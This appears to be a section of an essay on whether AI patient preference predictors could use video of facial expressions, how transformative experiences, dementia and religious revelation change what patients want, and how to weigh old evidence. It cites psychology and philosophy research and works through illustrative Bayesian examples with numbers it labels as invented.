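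Earp and colleagues welcome the point and reply that engineers could also fine-tune a P4 on video and sound. They also expect relatives and clinicians to help refine the model's first prediction, so the sister could describe the look. So a model can use video, but the video may not improve its prediction. Somebody has to record the movement, and the model has to infer from it what she felt, and then from that feeling which treatment she would want.

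### Recording the movement

Most of the looks relatives remember happened when nobody was filming. Families film weddings and birthdays, where people smile for the camera, but hardly anyone films a dinner conversation about a neighbour's stroke.

Even with footage, a model has to recognize what the body is doing, and the models of 2025 were often bad at this. In *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested models that answer questions about video on 86 mimed actions and found that they did significantly worse than people. Cho and colleagues regard understanding mime as a prerequisite for interpreting subtler gestures, so the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to use a model to interpret a patient's hand gestures.

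Another test uses point-light figures, in which a few dots stand for a human body. People can recognise an upright figure from a single frame. According to *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025), one version of Google's Gemini identified the dots as a constellation. Later versions did much better, but rotating the image by 20 degrees disrupted every model the researchers tried. This weakness could matter in hospitals, where patients in bed are seldom upright.

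Newer models may already have overcome some of these failures, and better cameras and more training data should help with the rest. The next two steps are harder to fix that way.

### From the face to the feeling

*Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on about 11,000 photographs of faces, asking them to pick an emotion from a list. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the photographs' existing labels 61.55% of the time, compared with about 13% for guessing. Most models recognised over 80% of the happy faces, but none recognised more than 43% of the fearful faces or 21% of the contemptuous ones. GPT-5 scored only 23% overall, largely because it tended to answer "neutral" when a picture was blurry. A smaller model that the team trained specially for faces did better than the general ones.

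But the scores measure agreement with the labels people gave the photographs, so a model could score 100% and still be wrong about what the person in the picture felt. In *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) complain that researchers confuse how a face looks to others with what the person feels, because they treat expressions as direct readouts of emotion. They also point out that research has traditionally used posed faces.

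*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) is a major challenge to the idea that feelings can be read from faces. It reviewed the evidence on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But the way people express an emotion varies between individuals and situations, and the same expression can accompany different emotions. Researchers had done too little to find out how context and culture affect these patterns.

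In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett says that people scowl on about 25% of the occasions when they are angry. How strongly a scowl indicates anger also depends on how often people scowl when they are not angry. If they did so 5% of the time, a scowl would be quite informative, because an angry person would be five times as likely to scowl, but at 25% it would be no evidence of anger.

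Barrett and colleagues also criticise the standard experiment, in which people match a face to one of a few emotion words. Participants can't answer that the person is puzzled, ill or in pain, so they appear to agree more than they do. When researchers supplied stories about other states, people readily called scowling faces "determined" and gasping faces "pained". Zhang and colleagues gave their models a similar list, which did not include pain. This omission would matter a lot if a model were used at a hospital bedside, though it hardly matters for sorting photographs.

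Psychologists still disagree about how strongly emotions are linked to facial expressions. Durán and Fernández-Dols's *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021) combined studies of the same six emotions. The average effect size for an emotion occurring together with its full predicted expression was 0.13, or 0.23 when partial expressions were included. The correlation between how strongly people said they felt an emotion and how strongly their faces showed it was 0.30. The paper concluded that the emotions do not reliably produce the predicted expressions. A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), interpreted the same numbers as evidence of a substantial link, up to one and a half times the average effect in social psychology.

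Both sides can be right about the numbers. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable for social psychology, and it means that differences in reported feeling account for about 9% of the variance in expression. That may be enough to support a theory of emotion, but any inference about what one woman feels from her expression on a single occasion is still very uncertain.

Later evidence is also mixed. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a review, found that spontaneous expressions were fairly consistent across cultures, especially for happiness, sadness and fear, though their frequency and intensity varied. By contrast, *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* reports that actors working from detailed scenarios portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. Viewers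 also judged photographs of the actors differently once they knew the scenario.

Pain is probably the feeling clinicians most want to recognise, and observers often misjudge it. For *Pain E-motion Faces Database (PEMF)*, researchers filmed people while a laser or pressure device hurt them and while they pretended to be in pain. Viewers judged the real pain to be real about 57% of the time and the pretended pain to be real 63% of the time. They also saw disgust, fear and surprise in the faces.

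A defender of the P4 can fairly answer some of this, because much of Barrett and colleagues' case is that people differ, and a P4 models one person. It would not need a universal rule for scowls if it had enough film of this woman scowling and a record of what she felt each time. Her sister has learned something like this over 50 years. A multimodal model would also have the words spoken at the time, and the study of actors suggests that such context changes how people interpret a face. But the record of what she felt would be hard to get, since someone would have had to keep asking her.

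General knowledge of body language doesn't fill that gap. *Mind the Motions* (2025), which built a test of this knowledge from 497 hours of sitcoms, films and reality shows, reports that language models are good at matching gestures to their documented meanings, and that human experts found this harder, probably because they had no context. But this patient may have crossed her arms for a reason other than the documented one. *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning* (2026) describes how models fail to grasp what speakers intend when their replies in a dialogue consist only of non-verbal signals. Including a few examples in the prompt improved the models' performance.

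### From the feeling to the treatment

Someone who knows exactly what a patient feels may still not know what she wants. The patient might look frightened when she hears the word "ventilator" but still want one because she is more frightened of dying.

A small study of patients with depression shows how easily the two can differ. Khaikin, Tiruvadi and colleagues interviewed 24 adults on film about their communication with a primary care doctor they had recently seen (*Machine Learning–Based Audiovisual Phenotyping for Measuring Communication, Shared Decision-Making, and Trust*, 2026). The patients also completed questionnaires on whether they and the doctor had made decisions together, how much effort the doctor had made, and how far they trusted the doctor. The researchers cut two clips from each interview, one about a good experience and one about a bad one. Three Hume AI models analysed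 the patient's face, tone of voice and words, and the researchers kept the three highest-scoring emotions from each model.

The analysis covered only six of the 24 people because, in the other recordings, the interviewer was on screen with the patient or the picture was too poor. Four of the six reported good communication. For three of those four, the models returned negative or neutral emotions, such as distress or confusion, even in the clip about a good experience. Results from the voice agreed best with the questionnaires, and results from the face agreed least.

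Khaikin and colleagues suggest that patients may report a good experience out of politeness, or because the doctor has power over them, while their faces show a different feeling. That could be true, but the face and voice models disagreed about one man of 58 who gave his doctor full marks for effort. As he talked about what had gone well, the face model's top emotions were pain, sadness and distress, while the voice model's were determination, excitement and amusement. These can hardly all reflect the same hidden feeling. The explanation also doesn't seem to fit a man of 24 who rated the communication badly but scored highest for amusement, joy and satisfaction on the face model in both of his clips.

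Another possible explanation is that the patients were frowning as they tried to remember their doctor's appointments. In the clips about good experiences, the face model's top result was "confusion" for four of the six patients, and "concentration" came second for three of them. Nobody seems to have asked the patients what they were feeling in the clips, so these results could reflect a hidden grievance, an effort to remember or a software error. Khaikin and colleagues acknowledge that people with depression may show little on their faces, and that they filmed the interviews after the appointments. Three of the authors have worked for Hume AI. An earlier abstract by Khaikin and colleagues suggested that the method might predict patients' engagement better than their own reports do, but the study did not track whether anyone stayed in treatment.

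The questionnaires in this study measured the patients' opinion of the doctor, and the clips showed how they looked and sounded while discussing it, so neither signal showed what the patients wanted. One 68-year-old woman left her appointment having decided to stop therapy. She gave the top score for shared decisions, but the face model returned confusion, distress and disappointment for her clip about a good experience. She might have regretted stopping, or been glad to stop but sad that she had ever needed therapy, and someone would have to ask her to find out.

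### How much a grimace should change the prediction

Even weak evidence can be useful if the model weights it correctly. Suppose a P4 trained on the woman's writings gives a 70% probability that she would refuse prolonged ventilation. Her husband then finds a video in which she grimaces as a friend describes being on a ventilator. If people who would refuse are twice as likely to grimace at this as people who would accept, the grimace has a likelihood ratio of 2.

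Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that ratio. A probability of 70% is odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.33. Doubling this gives about 4.67, and 4.67/(1 + 4.67) is about 82%, so the video has raised the probability of refusal by about 12 percentage points.

Now suppose she wrote to her sister that evening, "I couldn't stop pulling faces, the whole thing sounded horrible", and that the P4 had already used the letter to reach 70%. Given the letter, she would have grimaced whether she would refuse or accept, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 70%. A model that raised the probability because of the grimace would be counting the same evidence twice.

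This kind of overlap may be common, because words already carry much of what faces and voices convey. In *Can Language Models Understand Social Behavior in Clinical Conversations?*, Bedmutha, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked language models to judge social signals, such as warmth and dominance, using only transcripts of 91 visits to doctors. They describe two earlier studies of the same collection of visits, one that could model four signals from features of the voice and another that could predict 17 from text. The studies' methods differed too much to compare them fairly, but the text clearly contained a lot of social information. Irritation, sadness and attentiveness were among the hardest signals for the models to judge from text, so film may add most for those.

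A ratio of 2 may also be too high, because some information is lost at each of the three steps. Suppose 60% of people who would refuse ventilation feel dread when they hear about it, compared with 20% of those who would accept. People grimace 25% of the time when they feel dread and 10% of the time when they don't. Software flags 60% of the grimaces and, by mistake, 10% of the clips without one. The 25% comes from Barrett's figure for scowls, and the other numbers are made up. The example also assumes that a grimace depends only on the dread, and the software's flag only on the grimace.

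| What the modeller learns | Likelihood ratio | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the text | 1 | 70% |
| She felt dread | 3 | 88% |
| She grimaced | 1.46 | 77% |
| The software flagged a grimace | 1.18 | 73% |

So a feeling that would have been strong evidence moves the prediction by only three points. The sister's prediction might be more accurate than the one in the bottom row if she knows that this grimace always meant dread.

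Video also makes it easy to be far too confident. At about 30 frames per second, a 30-second clip contains some 900 frames, which may all show a single grimace. Khaikin and colleagues count this frame rate as an advantage because each clip supplies so many measurements. But a modeller who treated just five of the frames as independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise the probability of refusal from 70% to nearly 99%.

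### Behaviour after the loss of capacity

The woman on the ventilator is unconscious, so a movement of her face may be only a reflex. Many other patients lack capacity but can still show what they like and dislike. A man with advanced dementia, for example, turns his head from the spoon and pushes his plate away. He can't say why, and his daughter has to decide whether the staff should keep trying to feed him.

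Earp and colleagues write that we should certainly ask about such a patient's current attitudes, as far as he can express them. Those attitudes might indicate what he preferred when he had capacity, or they might deserve consideration in their own right. The daughter needs to distinguish between these possibilities, because the same gesture can be poor evidence of his earlier preferences and good evidence of his current attitudes.

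Pushing the plate away is probably weak evidence of his past wishes. He may have a sore mouth or trouble swallowing, or he may no longer recognise the food. If men who would once have wanted help with eating push their plates away as often as men who would have refused it, the likelihood ratio is 1, however hard he pushes. She could learn more from the gesture if it fitted something particular about him, for example if he had always hated being helped and still eats when someone puts the spoon in his own hand.

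Treated as a present preference, the gesture doesn't need to match anything he used to think. He doesn't want this mouthful now, which is a reason not to force it on him. This is much narrower than refusing life-sustaining treatment, which he may not even be able to conceive of. Unlike a prediction about his former self, it can also be tested. The daughter can try ice cream, come back in an hour, or have a dentist look at his teeth. If he then eats happily, he was objecting to the food or the pain.

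The hard case is a conflict between what someone wrote earlier and what his face and gestures show now. A man might have written, while well, that nobody should feed him by hand once he had forgotten his family, and now he opens his mouth eagerly for every spoonful. People will disagree about whether to keep feeding him, depending on whether they think his earlier, considered decision has authority over his later life or that his pleasure in the food is what matters now. Reading his face more accurately wouldn't settle this, because both sides already agree that he enjoys the food.

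The P4 is meant to estimate what a patient preferred when last autonomous, so it would address only the first of these considerations. If engineers kept adding film of the man after he had lost capacity, the model could learn from his rejection of the plate as though it were a considered choice. It would be safer to end the training data when he lost capacity, and to let the staff report his present behaviour to his daughter separately.

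### Who would have to be filmed

The filming would have to start while the patient was well to be of much use. Earp and colleagues say doctors should record a conversation only with the patient's explicit consent, after discussing the purpose, benefits and harms in detail. A patient who dislikes the idea could supply information in another way. One critic, Mertes, worries that patients will speak less openly if they know someone is recording. They might also control their facial expressions, particularly if they know software will search their faces for signs of dread.

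People who lose capacity suddenly, like our patient with the head injury, will mostly have left videos made for other reasons. Her husband might be able to authorise their use, as far as the law allows a proxy to. But the videos also show her friends, her doctor or her grandchildren, and he can't consent for all of them. Earp and colleagues point out that a P4 could run on a local computer, so that no personal data need go to a third party. Khaikin and colleagues kept their analysis on their own premises for privacy, and say that this gave them less capable tools than cloud services would have. Local storage limits who can see the videos, but it doesn't give the other people in them a say in how they are used.

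To learn how a grimace relates to a treatment choice, researchers would have to film many people besides the patient and her family. These volunteers would discuss ventilators and feeding tubes, and the researchers would record what each of them chose. None of the studies described here asked people which treatment they would want if they lost capacity, so none can supply the likelihood ratio that a P4 would need.

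A doctor who films a patient talking about ventilators can also ask her what she wants. If she winces, the doctor can ask why. Her answer would usually be better evidence than the wince, and it could go into an advance directive that same day. If she can't explain the wince, as with much tacit knowledge, the film may be worth keeping, provided that whoever watches it later also learns that she was asked and couldn't say why.

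## Experiences that change what a person wants

A doctor who asks a patient whether she would want a ventilator learns what she wants before she has lived on one. After six months on one, she might give a different answer, even if she had thought hard about the first. She would know what that life was like, and she might have come to care about different things. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative when it changes a person in both of these ways. She argues that people cannot choose such experiences rationally, at least not in the way they usually try to.

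In *Becoming a Vampire* (Paul, 2014), the first chapter of *Transformative Experience*, Paul asks the reader to imagine having one chance to become a vampire, through a painless bite. Vampires are strong, fast and attractive, but they have to avoid sunlight and drink blood, which can come from animals. All the reader's friends have already become vampires. They say they would never go back, but that they can't explain why to a human. Paul is wary of relying on their advice alone, because their preferences are now those of vampires.

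An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person what it is like and she could not have learned this any other way. Paul borrows an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a scientist called Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has read everything there is to know about the science of colour, but she learns what seeing red is like only when she leaves the room and sees something red. People learn in the same way when they first taste durian, a pungent fruit from Southeast Asia. An experience is personally transformative if it changes a person's core preferences or what it is like to be her. Tasting durian rarely does that, but Paul thinks having a first child is usually transformative in both ways.

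In *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit (2006) had already argued that decision theory has limits of this kind. She suggested that it works for middle-sized decisions, just as Newtonian physics works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. A big decision, such as whether to marry, can change a person's core beliefs and desires, and may be irreversible.

Experiences that people don't choose, such as a head injury or illness, can also transform them. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, trace many such experiences to human vulnerability and dependence, and point out that they can build up gradually. Someone with a slowly worsening disease may not notice her outlook change on any particular day, but after five years she may find her old priorities hard to recognise.

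### Paul's argument

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, applies the argument to a woman deciding whether to have her first child:

1. To choose rationally, she gives each possible outcome a value and a probability, and picks the option with the highest expected value.
2. In a personal decision like this one, the value of an outcome depends largely on what it would be like for her.
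3. She can't know what it is like to have a child of her own until she has one.
4. So she can't give that outcome even an approximate value.
5. So she can't rationally choose on the basis of what she thinks it would be like.

The conclusion also applies to staying childless, because she would be comparing that life with one she can't evaluate. Having a baby may also change the preferences she used to make the comparison. If she puts her career first now and her child first later, it isn't obvious which preference should guide her decision.

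Paul considers several ways the woman might still choose rationally, and rejects each. She might guess correctly how she will feel, but Paul thinks a lucky guess is not a rational basis for the choice. She might follow a cautious rule, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but she would still need to know how bad the outcomes are. Dividing the possibilities into "parenthood is wonderful" and "parenthood is awful" doesn't help either, because she would need to know how wonderful or how awful.

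Paul doesn't say that it is irrational to have children or to stay childless. People once had children because they needed an heir or more help on the farm, and her argument doesn't challenge those reasons. But she adds that what parenthood turns out to be like could outweigh every other consideration.

In *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, Villiger (2024) identifies three assumptions behind the argument: that decision theory has to describe how people should deliberate, using values they actually have in mind; that what an outcome would be like has to be central to the choice; and that the chooser has to work out what it would be like by imagining it. Critics have denied each assumption. Some hold that a transformative choice is just a very uncertain one, of the kind decision theory handles all the time.

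The second assumption does not fit every medical decision. The woman on the ventilator will probably never be able to judge that life from experience. If she would have refused prolonged ventilation, her reason may have been her beliefs about dignity or about what her family would go through. Paul's argument is a bigger problem in the case of a patient who would wake up paralysed and live for another 20 years.

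### Asking people who have been through it

Paul argues that asking parents isn't enough to learn what parenthood is like, just as a description isn't enough to learn what Vegemite tastes like. She thinks looking after a niece doesn't help much either, because it lacks the attachment and physical changes of parenthood.

Some philosophers think L. A. Paul sets too high a standard for rational choice. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa 2015) argues that a new experience often resembles familiar ones closely enough for a person to estimate how desirable it would be to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes the three philosophers' example of a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience and nobody can say what it was like, but it still seems rational to look. Sharadin (2015) holds that reasonable expectations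 are enough for a rational choice. For example, parents lose sleep and money, and many people without children already know what that is like.

Elizabeth Harman, another critic, suggests that someone who helped to bring up a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul replies that such a person may already have had the transforming experience, so becoming a parent would not transform her in the same way. This reply preserves Paul's definition, but it also means that the same experience can be transformative for one person and not for another. Paul's argument therefore applies to fewer people if many have already had experiences like nursing a parent or raising a brother.

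Villiger reports a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022), which found that people predicted their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This seems to count against Paul's view, although people could be equally bad at predicting both.

A couple could instead ignore their hunches and consult statistics on whether people with children are more satisfied than people without. Paul doubts they would like the result. Many of the studies she cites find lower average life satisfaction among parents with children at home, and one analysis of survey data found that no group of parents, whether divided by income, sex, race or education, had higher emotional well-being than non-parents. Other results were more mixed. She imagines Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but decides against having one because of figures like these.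 Paul finds it bizarre that Sally's own feelings should play no part in the decision.

In *Transformative Experience*, a review of Paul's book, Bykvist (2015) sees nothing bizarre about Sally changing her mind about having a child. If she wanted a child because she thought it would make her happy, and then found out that it probably wouldn't, she had a good reason to change her mind. He thinks she would give up her autonomy only if she let a social scientist decide for her. He also argues that if an experience is good for her because she will like it, she needs evidence about whether she will like it but doesn't need to know what it will feel like.

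### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own solution is that the woman, who can't evaluate parenthood, can instead ask herself whether she wants to discover what it is like and who she would become. If she values that discovery, whether or not the experience turns out to be pleasant, she can rationally choose to become a parent.

Few philosophers have accepted this, and Villiger sets out their main objections. If the feel of parenthood can swamp every other value, it can presumably swamp the value of discovery too. It is also unclear what sort of value discovery has. If it lies in how discovering feels, the woman can't know it beforehand. Otherwise, it is one of the values that Paul says the feel of parenthood might swamp. Bykvist adds that many normal people, including himself, don't care about discovery for its own sake. Most people would also think that a parent who had a child mainly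 to find out what it was like had failed to consider the child.

Discovery also gives no guidance when both options are new. A patient with a failing heart who must choose between life on a machine and palliative care has never tried either. She could perhaps try the machine to find out what it is like, and then stop. Ullmann-Margalit similarly recommends making big decisions smaller and keeping a way back, as couples do when they live together before they marry. A trial of ventilation can do this for a patient who is awake. The unconscious woman would learn nothing from a two-week trial, though her doctors would learn more about her prognosis.

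### Giving weight to two selves

Even a person who could foresee how she would feel might not know which feelings should guide her. A post on OUPblog about adopting a child lists three options: her values when she starts the process, the values she may have later, or some compromise between them.

Richard Pettigrew has worked out a detailed compromise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group, each with its own way of valuing outcomes, and bases the decision on a weighted sum of their values. He deals with uncertainty about the future self by looking at how other people's preferences changed after the same experience.

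A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the weights. A teacher is thinking of entering a monastery. Staying in his present life is worth 6 to him, and because it would not change him, it would still be worth 6 to him later. Entering is worth 2 to him as he is now, but if he enters he will come to value the life at 9. If w is the weight on his present self and 1 − w the weight on his later self, then:

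value of entering = 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w

This is more than 6 only if w is less than 3/7, or about 43%. With equal weights, entering is worth 5.5, so he should stay. If he thinks his later self deserves 60% of the weight, entering is worth 6.2 and he should enter.

Suppose he learns that only 70% of men like him come to value the life at 9, while the others are disappointed and value it at 1. The average for the later self is then 6.6, and entering scores higher only if w is below about 13%. Evidence about other monks has changed the answer a great deal, but it doesn't determine what w should be.

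Paul objects that Pettigrew's approach treats a man's future self as a third party, when the difficulty was how the man could see that future as his own. She also objects that it assumes we can compare the two selves' values on one scale. In the example, if the later self's enthusiasm ought to count as 18 instead of 9, entering scores higher whenever w is below 75%. Pettigrew has proposed a method for matching the scales, though philosophers disagree about whether any such method works.

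The weights may also change. A man who has been a monk for ten years may think the teacher he used to be deserves hardly any weight, while the teacher might have thought the same of the monk he would become.

### Predicting for somebody else

Paul's argument is about what a chooser can foresee by imagining her own future. An observer can predict from other people's cases instead. A researcher who has never considered religious life could follow 1,000 novices for five years and report how many were glad they had entered. She could also predict which teachers will enter religious life, even if Paul is right that they have no rational way of deciding. Demographers similarly forecast how many children people will have.

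The observer instead has to find the right group to compare the person with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example based on Sarah Moss's work. Suppose half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have one can't simply take 50% as her own chance. A model with detailed records might place her in the right group more often than she could herself, provided the records include whatever makes the difference.

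Paul suspects that better data can help only to a limited extent, because telling which group she belongs to would take a kind of self-knowledge a person can't yet have. That is a reason for caution about individual predictions, but researchers can test whether records made before an experience predict people's reactions to it. According to Villiger, Paul also allows an exception for heroin, accepting that someone can refuse it both rationally and authentically without imagining its effects, because science is so clear about the long-term harm.

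Even if the predictions are good, someone must still decide whose preferences they should serve, and in medicine those preferences can differ greatly. Villiger quotes a 2016 article by Carel, Kidd and Pettigrew, which reports that people with conditions such as paraplegia, kidney failure and cancer consistently rate their well-being higher than healthy people imagine it would be. A P3 built on a survey of mostly healthy adults would learn the healthy people's view.

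Suppose a patient would survive an operation but live with paralysed legs. In this invented example, 70% of healthy people like her say they would refuse the operation, and 80% of people like her who had it are glad a year later. A model can accurately report both findings, which don't contradict each other. A surrogate who decides as the patient would have the day before her accident will follow the first figure, while one who wants her to have a life she will be glad of will give more weight to the second.

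Substituted judgement seems to favour the first, since it means deciding as the patient would have if able. But it is not quite clear what "able" includes. It could refer to the patient as she was before the accident, to that same woman after a long talk with people who use wheelchairs, or to the woman she would be after a year of using one herself. The second figure should also be read with care, because patients who found the life unbearable may have died or declined to answer the survey.

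### Dementia and earlier wishes

Dementia raises the same question about a person who may still have preferences but can no longer make a considered choice. Villiger summarises two relevant works from 2020. Walsh argues that an advance directive about dementia may carry little moral weight, because its writer doesn't know what the disease will be like or how it may change her preferences. Paul raises the further possibility that the self who wrote the directive is not the self it affects.

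Walsh's point about ignorance is a good reason to doubt a directive that rests on a forecast of misery. A man who writes "I would be wretched in a care home" might be wrong, and his contentment there would be evidence that he was. The point has less force against a man who writes that he doesn't want his daughter to give up her job to look after him, because he can know that without knowing what dementia feels like.

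Taken literally, Paul's point would undermine more than directives. A P4 trained on the man's old letters would be predicting someone else's wishes, and so would his daughter when she tried to recall what he used to say. Yet most people would still think that he was her father and that he owned the house. The philosopher Rebecca Chan offers a way to reconcile these ideas. In her view, someone can remain the same person metaphysically while his practical identity, made up of his goals and core preferences, changes.

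People sometimes try to settle in advance whether their present or future self should have authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune and fears that it will corrupt him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. If he later asks her to help him keep the money, she has to decide whether to be loyal to the younger man or the older one, and she can't settle that by knowing him better.

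A binding directive in effect gives all the weight to the earlier self, and a rule that staff should follow only present wishes gives it none. Pettigrew's approach allows the earlier self some weight. Staff might then hand-feed the man with dementia, who now enjoys it despite having refused it in advance, but not take him to hospital for surgery. That seems humane, though he never asked for this compromise before or after he fell ill.

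### Measuring how preferences change

None of these arguments establishes how often patients change their minds about treatment. To measure that, researchers have to ask the same patients about the same scenarios repeatedly as their illness advances. They also have to separate real changes of mind from inconsistent answers, because people sometimes answer differently when nothing has happened to them.

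Suppose, with invented figures, that researchers ask patients whether they would accept or refuse ventilation, and that 10% give a different answer when asked again after a week and 25% do after a year. If patients are as inconsistent after a year as after a week, only about 19% have really changed their minds. Of that group, 90% would give a different answer, as would 10% of the other patients. These make up about 17% and 8% of all patients, which adds up to the 25% observed. Reporting that a quarter of patients changed their minds would therefore overstate the effect of the illness.

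The overall split between accepting and refusing can also stay the same while individual patients change their minds. If equal numbers switch in each direction, 60% of patients may refuse ventilation in both years. A P3 built on the first survey would still have the right average, but a P4 trained on the first year's letters could be out of date for every patient who switched.

Patients who die or lose capacity stop answering questions in these studies, but hospitals want predictions for the patients who lose capacity. A study that counts only patients who completed every interview may miss changes late in an illness. Interviews a year apart might miss them too, since a patient could change her mind in March and lose capacity in April.

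### Old records and old memories

This kind of change motivates Bishop's complaint about static data. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives' memories are static too, which is a good answer to anyone who assumes that a relative's information must be more recent. The emails a patient sent last month are more up to date than the memories of a brother who last talked seriously with her ten years ago.

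The reply is weaker when a relative watched the change happen. A woman who used to dread depending on others might, during a long illness, stop minding that her husband washes her. He would know because he was there, even if she never wrote it down. He might also be fooling himself, since the belief would comfort him.

Records may do better with slow changes. A family that sees someone every day can fail to notice a shift that is plain in ten years of dated letters. But the model has to use the dates. If engineers leave them out, the model may mix a convert's current beliefs with her earlier atheism and predict a choice that fits neither.

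Old evidence misleads mainly when people ignore the possibility that something has changed since. Suppose a patient's letters from five years ago imply a 90% probability that she would refuse ventilation if her outlook were unchanged. There is a 20% chance that her illness has changed her outlook, and patients with such a change refuse 40% of the time. The overall probability that she would refuse is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%.

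So Bishop's complaint is fair against a P4 that would still report 90%, but a model can use old data without assuming that the patient stayed the same. The 20% and 40% used here are made up, and real figures would be hard to find. They can't be worked out from her own letters and would have to come from studies that followed other patients through similar illnesses. Her husband doesn't have these figures either, though he may be the best judge of whether she had changed.

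### Models in which preferences move

Some researchers build change into the mathematics from the start. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, are concerned with AI systems that people use for a long time, such as recommender systems and chatbots. They argue that such systems help to form the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. Their basic formula, slightly simplified, is:

(x′, θ′, b′) ~ P( · | x, θ, b, a, m)

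Here x is the state of the world, θ (theta) is the person's preferences, b is her beliefs, a is what the AI system does, and m is how its designers have arranged the interaction, including how it frames her options. The marks on the left indicate the next moment. In this formula, what she will want next depends, with some randomness, on all five. In the logistic model of a fixed preference, θ stays the same whatever the system does.

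The questions that engineers ask a patient while she is well might change her preferences, although a P4's predictions can't once she is unconscious. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preferences were weak. Somebody with no settled view on feeding tubes may have a fairly firm one after playing a phone game about them. The model would then have an accurate record of a preference that the game helped to create.

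Kanwal and Tran propose five limits on a system's influence, rather than trying to prevent all influence, which they think is impossible. A system should not set a person's short-term wants against her deeper values, make her factual beliefs less accurate, or shift her preferences too far or too fast. She should be able to endorse the result afterwards. When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. They present this as a sketch, with no experiments, and leave others to choose the measures and thresholds.

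The limit on influence compares a person's preferences with what they would have been under some baseline, such as talking to a human adviser. Suppose the probability that a patient wants ventilation would stay at 50% if she talked only to her doctor, but rises to 55%, 60% and then 65% over three conversations with a chatbot. The gaps from the baseline are 5, 10 and 15 points, which add up to 30. Kanwal and Tran would cap both the total and the gap at any one time. They call the second cap a limit on speed, but in their formula it limits distance from the baseline. A cap of 10 points would rule out the third conversation, even though the probability never rose by more than 5 points at a time, but would allow a sudden jump from 50% to 60%.

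Their requirement of later endorsement runs into the problem of the two selves. The teacher will be glad of his choice whether he enters the monastery or stays in his old life, so both choices meet the requirement and it can't help him decide. Someone whom a system had skilfully manipulated might also endorse the result, so Kanwal and Tran need the other limits.

Kanwal and Tran build on earlier work by Carroll and colleagues, who also treat preferences as something an AI system's actions can change. One cautious rule in that work accepts a course of action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. Entering the monastery fails, because the teacher as he is now values it at 2 and his present life at 6. Doing nothing always passes, and Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would probably recommend doing nothing in most real situations.

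In a hospital, it can be hard to say what counts as doing nothing. For a nurse on the night shift, it means leaving a patient's ventilator running, while for the doctor who first saw the patient, it would have meant never connecting her to one.

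## Spiritual insight and existential revelation

Some religious patients' treatment choices are among the easiest to predict. Jehovah's Witnesses believe that the Bible forbids them to accept blood, and many carry a signed card refusing transfusion, which serves as an advance directive. The faith lets each member decide whether to accept certain products made from blood, so a Witness may still leave some questions open. But her main commitment is stable, and she can state it.

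A revelation usually has none of these advantages. For example, a retired engineer of 71 with heart failure might have told his family in letters for twenty years that he wants every treatment available. One night in hospital he has an experience that he can't describe. In the morning he tells a nurse that he is no longer afraid and that nobody needs to keep him going. Two days later he loses consciousness. His letters suggest that he would want a ventilator, and the only evidence against this is his remark to the nurse.

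All the palliative care staff interviewed for *Palliative Professionals' Views on the Importance of Religion, Belief, and Spiritual Identities* thought that people facing death are often drawn to religion or spirituality, including some who had never shown any interest. But a patient who starts praying again may want the same care as before, and this finding doesn't show how often such a turn reverses what a patient wants from treatment.

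### James's four marks

William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, gave the best-known description of such experiences in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902). He listed four marks of a mystical state and thought the first two were enough to identify one. Each would cause a preference model a different kind of trouble:

- Ineffability: the person says that words cannot adequately report what the state contained. James compares this to being in love, which people understand only if they have been in love themselves. A model trained on text would have little to learn from.
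- Noetic quality: the state seems to the person to be a state of knowledge, an insight into truths that reasoning doesn't reach. The engineer would say that he had discovered something, but a preference model has no place to record a discovery about what matters, only a change in what he wants.
- Transiency: the state rarely lasts more than an hour or two, and people remember it imperfectly. Nobody is likely to have recorded it, and a modeller would have to find out whether its effects last longer than the state itself.
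- Passivity: the person feels that his own will is suspended, sometimes as if a higher power were holding him. Since he did not reason his way to the change, his earlier letters may contain no sign that it was coming.

Passivity also distinguishes a revelation from most of the choices that Paul discusses, because the engineer never decided to have one.

The nurse's note is the only evidence of the engineer's change, so the prediction depends heavily on how much weight the note gets. Suppose his letters alone imply a 10% probability that he would refuse the ventilator. If people who would refuse are 12 times as likely to make such a remark as people who would accept, the note raises the probability to 57%. If they are only three times as likely, because frightened patients often say calm things that they don't act on, it rises to 25%. These ratios are invented, and real ones would have to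 come from studies of other patients who said similar things. If a language model were simply fine-tuned on all his letters and the one short note, the note would probably have almost no influence on its predictions.

### What exactly is beyond words

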